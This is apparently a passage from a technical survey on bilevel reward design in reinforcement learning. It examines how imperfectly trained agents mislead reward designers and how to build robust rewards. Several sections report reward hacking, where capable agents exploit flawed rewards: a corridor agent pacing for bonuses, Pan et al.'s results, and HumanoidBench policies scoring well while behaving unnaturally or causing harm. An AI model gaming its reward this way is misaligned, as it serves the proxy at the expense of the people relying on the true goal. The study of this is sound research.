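Designers rarely work with a true best response. They stop training when the learning curve flattens or the budget runs out, and treat the result as the agent's response to the reward. This can mislead them in three ways. They may misjudge how good a reward is. They may change the reward in the wrong direction, since the gradient is more sensitive to training errors than the value is. Or they may find the reward that is best for the agent they have, then get a bad outcome when they use it with a better-trained agent.

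### How far a small inner gap can move the outcome

If the agent has an entropy bonus, good training keeps the designer's estimate of the outcome close to the truth. Suppose that the temperature is $\tau$ and that the agent's Bellman penalty, its one-step loss from a random starting state, is at most $\epsilon$. Shen and colleagues prove that

$$\|\pi-\pi^*(x)\|^2\le\frac{\epsilon}{\tau},\qquad |f^*-f^*_\epsilon|\le L\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\tau}}.$$

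Here $f^*$ is the best outer value with an exact agent, $f^*_\epsilon$ is the best outer value when the designer can pair $x$ with any policy whose penalty is at most $\epsilon$, and $L$ bounds how fast the outer objective changes with the policy.

The argument is short for the entropy bonus. The Bellman penalty is $\tau$ times the average KL divergence from the policy to the best response, and by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is at least the squared distance between the two. That gives the first bound. For the second, take the best pair with an inexact policy and replace the policy by the exact best response to the same $x$. The outer value changes by at most $L\sqrt{\epsilon/\tau}$, and the new pair is a legitimate solution of the original problem. (With many states, the squared distance has to be an average over starting states. The printed lemma leaves this weighting out, and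 with 100 equally likely starting states the errors can be ten times as large as it allows.)

The bound weakens as the temperature falls. In the three-action example, $L=\sqrt2$, so a gap of 0.001 allows an error of 0.06 at $\tau=0.5$, 0.2 at $\tau=0.05$ and 0.6 at $\tau=0.005$. At $\tau=0.0005$, the same gap allows an error of 2, the whole range of the designer's objective.

Close to a tie, the errors really are this large. At $x=0.5$ and $\tau=0.005$, an agent that always takes the variant loses only the entropy bonus, $\tau\log2\approx0.0035$, but the designer gets −1 instead of −0.5. At $x=0$, the bound is far too pessimistic for a low temperature, because the error there depends on how strongly the agent prefers the shortcut. When probability moves from the shortcut to the variant, the agent loses half as much as the designer, so an agent with no entropy bonus and a gap of 0.001 can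 leave the designer at most 0.002 worse off.

### A tolerance of one part in a hundred million

No such bound holds for bilevel problems in general, even when they look harmless. Beck and colleagues construct one in which the designer picks $x_1$ and $x_2$, each from an interval that starts at 1 or above, and the agent picks eight numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{designer:}\quad&\max\; x_1-2y_7+y_8,\\
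\text{agent:}\quad&\max\; y_1-y_6\,(x_1+x_2-y_7-y_8)\\
&\text{subject to } y_1+y_6=\tfrac12,\quad y_i^2\le y_{i+1}\text{ for } i=1,\dots,5,\\
&y_1,\dots,y_6\ge0,\quad 0\le y_7\le x_1,\quad -x_2\le y_8\le x_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The agent does better with a smaller $y_6$, but the chain of squares keeps $y_6$ at or above $y_1^{32}$, which is about $2\times10^{-10}$ when $y_1$ is just under one half. Because $y_6$ is positive, the agent has a strict but tiny preference for $y_7=x_1$ and $y_8=x_2$. The designer therefore gets $x_2-x_1$ and should make $x_1$ as small as possible.

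Numerical solvers allow small violations of nonlinear constraints. With a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, a solver accepts $y_6=0$, and the agent's objective then no longer depends on $y_7$ and $y_8$. Under the optimistic convention, the agent picks $y_7=0$ and $y_8=x_2$, which would give the designer $x_1+x_2$, so the solver makes $x_1$ as large as possible. Suppose $x_1$ can range from 1 to 1,000 and $x_2$ from 1 to 2. The true solution has $x_1=1$ and a value of 1. The solver reports $x_1=1000$ and a value of 1,002, but with an exact agent the designer would get −998. The error grows without bound as the range of $x_1$ widens. Tightening the tolerance helps little, because adding one more variable to the chain causes the same failure at a tolerance of $10^{-19}$.

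The problem has none of the usual warning signs. The agent's feasible set is convex and bounded, Slater's condition holds, the agent has a unique best response to every $x$, the bilevel problem has a unique solution, and all the constraint coefficients are 1.

Beck and colleagues' example concerns feasibility rather than training error. A softmax policy always satisfies its constraints, because its probabilities are positive and add up to one however badly the agent is trained. But the underlying cause, an agent that is almost indifferent, also occurs in training. In the example, choosing $y_7=0$ instead of 1,000 worsens the agent's objective by less than $3\times10^{-7}$. An agent that satisfied every constraint but stopped that far short of its optimum could mislead the designer just as badly.

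They also prove that errors in linear bilevel problems are at most proportional to the tolerance. This result applies only partly to reward design, because $x$ appears in the agent's constraints in their linear problem, while a reward parameter appears in the agent's objective. In the three-action example, a penalty of $0.5+10^{-9}$ leaves the shortcut within $10^{-9}$ of optimal, yet the only optimal policy is to take the variant. A solver with an ordinary tolerance would report 0 for that penalty, but an exact agent would deliver −1.

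### A gradient with the wrong sign

An agent can be trained well enough to give a rough estimate of the outcome and still lead the designer to change the reward in the wrong direction. At $\tau=0.5$ and $x=0$, the softmax agent in the three-action example takes the intended action, the shortcut and the variant with probabilities 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, and the hypergradient is −0.206. Suppose instead that the agent has barely tried the variant, and that its policy is (0.119, 0.880, 0.001). The probabilities of the first two actions are in the correct ratio, and the regularised return is 2.07, about 6% below the best possible value of 2.20. The gradient with respect to the logits has norm 0.004, so the policy is close to one of the false stationary points that softmax policies are prone to, and the agent would count as converged under most stopping rules.

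The softmax formula for the hypergradient now gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{shortcut})\,[\pi(\text{intended})-\pi(\text{variant})]}{\tau}=\frac{0.880\times(0.119-0.001)}{0.5}=+0.208.$$

The formula gives almost exactly the right size but the wrong sign. A penalty makes the agent take the shortcut less often, and the formula divides the lost probability between the other two actions in proportion to how often the agent takes them now. Since the agent takes the variant only one time in a thousand, nearly all of that probability seems to go to the intended action.

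If the agent never finds the variant, every later gradient also points upwards. At $x=3$ this agent takes the intended action 98% of the time, and the designer expects a value of 0.98. An agent that finds the variant takes the variant 73% of the time, and the designer gets −0.46. Leaving the penalty at zero would have been better, since the designer would get −0.15 from the same agent. The shortfall of the agent that misses the variant has grown from 6% to 39% of the best return, but its learning curve doesn't show this.

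How accurate would the agent have to be? In this example the formula's output changes with the policy at a rate of at most $\sqrt2/\tau$, so combining it with the first bound above gives

$$\text{error in the slope}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{\tau^{3/2}}.$$

The bound guarantees that the slope has the correct sign only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.0027, or 0.12% of the best return. This is stricter than necessary, but not by a huge factor. The policy (0.154, 0.691, 0.154) is less than 1% short of the best return and already gives a slope of zero, so a slightly worse agent can give a positive slope. Cutting the temperature $\tau$ to a tenth makes the bound on the value about three times as large and the bound on the slope about 32 times as large.

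Penalty methods amplify training errors in another way. Shen and colleagues' algorithm PBRL multiplies any error in its trained reference policy by $\lambda$. With $\lambda=100$, an error of 0.01 in that policy's probability of taking the shortcut shifts the gradient for $x$ by 1, several times the size of the hypergradient. Their convergence proof therefore requires $\lambda^2$ times the squared error of the penalty's gradient to be small on average over the run, though it allows more error while $x$ and the policy are still changing in large steps.

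They argue that this accuracy is practical to reach. Policy mirror descent, a method that repeatedly shifts a policy towards the actions with higher estimated values, needs a number of steps proportional to $\log(\lambda^2/\epsilon)$, so making $\lambda$ ten times larger adds a fixed number of steps. But that rate requires good estimates of every action's value, and the agent above fails because it has no good estimate for the variant.

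Its gradient would be correct if the agent's probability of taking the variant stayed at 0.001 whatever the designer did. The true slope would then be +0.210, and the designer should raise the penalty. The calculation goes wrong only because another agent, or the same one after more training, will find the variant.

### Rewards that make up for a weak agent

Much of the literature on optimal rewards aims to fit a reward to a limited agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed reward that differs from the designer's own goal can improve the performance of an agent with limited abilities. Sorg and colleagues built their gradient method on this idea. Fitting the reward to a limited agent makes good sense when the designer will deploy that same agent.

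In a corridor with a goal at the end, reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode. An agent that looks only one step ahead sees no reward until it stands next to the goal, so the designer adds 1 for every step towards it. The short-sighted agent now walks straight to the goal, so this reward is nearly ideal for it.

An agent that looks further ahead can step back without penalty and collect the bonus again. One step from the goal, entering is worth $1+10=11$, while stepping back and forth forever is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. At a discount factor of 0.95, stepping back and forth is worth 9.7, so the agent enters. At 0.96 it is worth 12.2, so the agent turns back one step from the goal and never enters. A designer who tested this reward only with discount factors up to 0.95 would have seen the agent behave perfectly every time.

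A learned reward can also cancel out mistakes in the agent's learning rule. Gupta and colleagues prove two such results for BARFI, their method for blending a reward with a hint. The usual policy-gradient step omits a factor $\gamma^t$ that should discount later states, so it isn't the gradient of any objective. They prove that some learned reward and learned discount factor together make this step equal to the correct step for the primary reward. They prove the same for an agent that learns from old data without correcting for the different policy that collected it.

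In the old-data case, a reward that corrects for the agent's error can teach an agent without that error the wrong action. Say two actions, A and B, are worth 1 and 0.8 to the designer. The agent currently takes A a quarter of the time, but its stored data come from a policy that took each action half the time. To learn correctly, it should weight each reward from A by $0.25/0.5=0.5$ and each reward from B by $0.75/0.5=1.5$. An agent that leaves out these weights still makes the correct update, towards A, if the designer includes them in the reward, making it 0.5 for A and 1.2 for B. But an agent that uses the weights properly, or collects its own data, learns from this reward to choose B.

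Gupta and colleagues present this compensation as an advantage of BARFI, and it is one while the reward keeps adapting to the agent. It becomes a problem when the designer freezes the reward and passes it on, because the right compensation depends on the current policy, data and learning rule.

Saxena and Aggarwal's objective makes the dependence explicit, since it scores the policy that one particular training algorithm returns. They guarantee that this policy is close to optimal, up to a limit set by what the network can represent, but the guarantee gives little information about what another nearly optimal policy would be worth to the designer. Their objective is tied to a single training procedure, even though they object to unrolling because it ties the derivative to one.

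### Evidence from better optimisers

In the three-action example, the two penalties swap places as the agent improves:

| Agent | Designer's value at x = 0 | Designer's value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Has barely tried the variant (τ = 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Softmax best response (τ = 0.5) | −0.15 | −0.46 |
| Exact best response (no entropy bonus) | 0 | −1 |

Real rewards show signs of the same problem. Booth et al. (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, confirmed in computational experiments that a reward can overfit to a learning algorithm and its settings. They then watched experts design rewards under controlled conditions and found the same overfitting. The experts typically judged each action in each state separately, whereas the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. The corridor bonus is an example of this mistake, because each step towards the goal deserves credit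 on its own, but the agent can increase its total by pacing up and down.

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt ran the most direct test of stronger agents on a fixed reward. They trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in four environments, varying the agents' network size, training time, action precision and observation quality. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse on the true objective. In some cases, performance on the true objective dropped suddenly at a certain level of capability, much as the agent in the corridor changes its behaviour between discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96.

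More recent work addresses this question but does not settle it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code, trains a policy on each, studies the results and revises the code. Nearly all the evidence these systems gather about a reward comes from one training procedure with a fixed budget. In one round of a system called Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. When a policy never succeeds in such a test, the reward may be bad, or the policy may need more than a million steps of training.

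The paper's own two systems, which did best overall, make the score depend even more on the training run. They start new policies from earlier ones, so the latest reward's score can partly reflect what the agent learned from previous rewards. They also keep the version of each policy that scored highest during training on the reward it was trained with. This was one of only four design choices, out of 30 tested, that clearly helped.

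In a small study, two of the researchers watched videos of the resulting policies. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned a similar reward. In a care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

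These results show that agents could score highly while behaving badly, but not that better agents are more likely to do so. The study didn't vary the agents' ability, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were zero, so policies with low scores looked unnatural too. The study also measured success by the reference reward, so much of the fault lies in the outer objective, and a perfect best response to every candidate reward wouldn't have fixed that. The researchers hypothesise that the gap between score and natural behaviour will widen as the systems improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective.

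### Checks on a finished reward

Beck and colleagues recommend checking a bilevel solution after computing it. In reward design, the simplest check on a gradient is a finite difference, which compares the outcomes of agents trained at two nearby values of $x$. With softmax best responses at $x=0$ and $x=0.2$, the slope is −0.22, close to the true −0.206. But if both agents have barely tried the variant, the slope is +0.24, which confirms the wrong sign. A finite difference catches errors in the formula or the code, such as a truncated series, but not a gap in the agent's experience unless the new agents fill that gap.

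Measuring the slope also takes many training runs. If the outcome varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the designer has to train 200 agents at each end of a step of 0.2 to measure the slope with a standard error of 0.05. Comparing the beginning and end of the whole search takes far fewer agents. The true difference between $x=0$ and $x=3$ is −0.31, and training five new agents at each end is enough to measure it with a standard error of 0.06. This comparison doesn't measure the slope, but it shows whether the search has made things better or worse, which is more important.

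McKinney and colleagues recommend training new agents on the final reward from scratch. The agents' starting points need to differ enough to lead to different behaviour. If every agent begins by imitating the same recordings, and nobody in the recordings uses the variant, changing the random seed won't help much. Finding a rare variant also takes many runs. If one agent in ten finds it, five agents will all miss it 59% of the time, and it takes 29 agents for a 95% chance that at least one finds it.

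A designer can test a finished reward by training a stronger agent on it, with a longer run, a larger network or a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. If the stronger agent earns more reward, the original agent was not a best response, and the difference is a lower bound on its inner gap. If the outer value also falls, the reward only worked because the original agent was weak. If the stronger agent finds nothing better, the test is less informative, because both agents may have missed the same behaviour.

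A scripted policy can expose the problem without any training, as one did on HumanoidBench. The designer scripts the behaviour they fear and calculates the reward it would earn. In the three-action example at $x=3$, always taking the variant earns 1.5, while the agent the designer trusts earns 0.96. The calculation is simple, but someone has to think of the variant first.

For a small problem with known transition probabilities, the designer can limit how much better any other response could be. Any $V$ that satisfies the Bellman inequality puts a ceiling of $\sum_s\rho(s)V(s)$ on every policy's return, so the inner gap is at most that ceiling minus the agent's return. In the example at $x=3$, $V=1.5$ satisfies the inequality, so the agent's return is at most 0.54 below the optimum. A neural-network agent's estimated values don't provide this guarantee, because nobody can check the inequality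 in every state the agent might reach.

### Rewards that tolerate a nearly optimal agent

Instead of checking a reward afterwards, the designer can look for one that works for every agent that comes close to a best response. With an allowance of $\delta$ for the agent's inner gap, the new hyper-objective is

$$F_\delta(x)=\min_\pi\; f(x,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(x,\pi)\ge J^*(x)-\delta .$$

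At $\delta=0$ this is the pessimistic convention. A positive $\delta$ also protects against agents that aren't quite optimal. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) studies this for games between a leader and a follower who may pick any single action within $\delta$ of the best. *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) uses it to protect the designer's constraints, such as a limit on total harm that must hold for every nearly optimal policy.

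In the three-action example without an entropy bonus, the shortcut is the agent's best action for any $x$ below 0.5, and each unit of probability on the variant costs the agent $0.5-x$. An agent with an allowance of $\delta$ can therefore take the variant with probability up to $\delta/(0.5-x)$, which gives these worst cases for the designer:

| Penalty x | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
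| 0 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 0.5 or more | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For penalties below 0.5, the ordinary hyper-objective is flat, but the robust one slopes towards a penalty of zero, where the agent most strongly prefers the shortcut. The robust hyper-objective is still flat above 0.5.

To compute the worst case, Besançon and colleagues use duality when the agent's problem is convex. For a tabular agent, duality has a concrete meaning. The worst nearly optimal policy is what an agent would do if it were trained on

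$$\beta\,J(x,\pi)-f(x,\pi)$$

for a suitable weight $\beta\ge0$. This is the tilted agent of the penalty method with the tilt reversed, so that it leans against the designer. At $x=0$ and $\beta=2$, the shortcut scores $2\times2-0=4$ and the variant scores $2\times1.5+1=4$. The adversarial agent is indifferent between them, and with $\delta=0.05$ it can afford to take the variant 10% of the time. A designer with a neural-network agent could run the same test without a guarantee, by training such an agent at several values of $\beta$ and looking at those that stay within the allowance.

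Wu and colleagues reach a similar kind of robustness through their interior-point rewards, for a designer who only counts visits to certain states. Suppose that the agent's best plan beats every worse one by at least $b$. They prove that a softmax agent at temperature $\tau$ still gives the designer at least a fraction

$$1-\frac{2\tau\log|A|}{b\,(1-\gamma)}$$

of the value that an exact agent would give, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The reason is simple. The entropy bonus is worth at most $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$ over a whole run, so the agent never sacrifices more reward than that, and each bit of probability it puts on a worse plan costs at least $b$ times as much. (This argument even gives the bound without the factor of 2.) The guarantee is cautious. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a lead of 0.5, it promises 90% of the value only for temperatures below about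 0.0016. They also prove that the same rewards do nearly as well as possible against any agent within $\delta$ of optimal. In their experiments, the robust rewards held up better than the standard solution in every test case and took little extra computing time.

The available rewards may not provide the lead $b$. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* uses a related margin, which is negative if the follower has an action that is never a best response. In the three-action example, the intended action is never a best response because it falls at least 0.5 short of the best action at every penalty. The designer can therefore make the shortcut a robust choice, but not the intended action.

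Computing a robust design may also be hard. *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) recalls that the linear version can be solved in polynomial time under suitable independence conditions, while the nonlinear version is strongly NP-hard. Reward design falls outside the linear case because the agent's return multiplies the reward parameter by the visit counts.

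A more basic limitation is that all these designs need $J^*(x)$, the best return available to the agent. At $x=3$, the agent that has barely tried the variant seems to be earning close to the maximum. A designer who took its return as $J^*$ and considered only the intended action and the shortcut would find the reward very robust. With $\delta=0.05$, the worst case would be about 0.97, since each unit of probability moved to the shortcut lowers the agent's return by 2. This calculation omits an agent that knows about the variant, which would earn 50% more.
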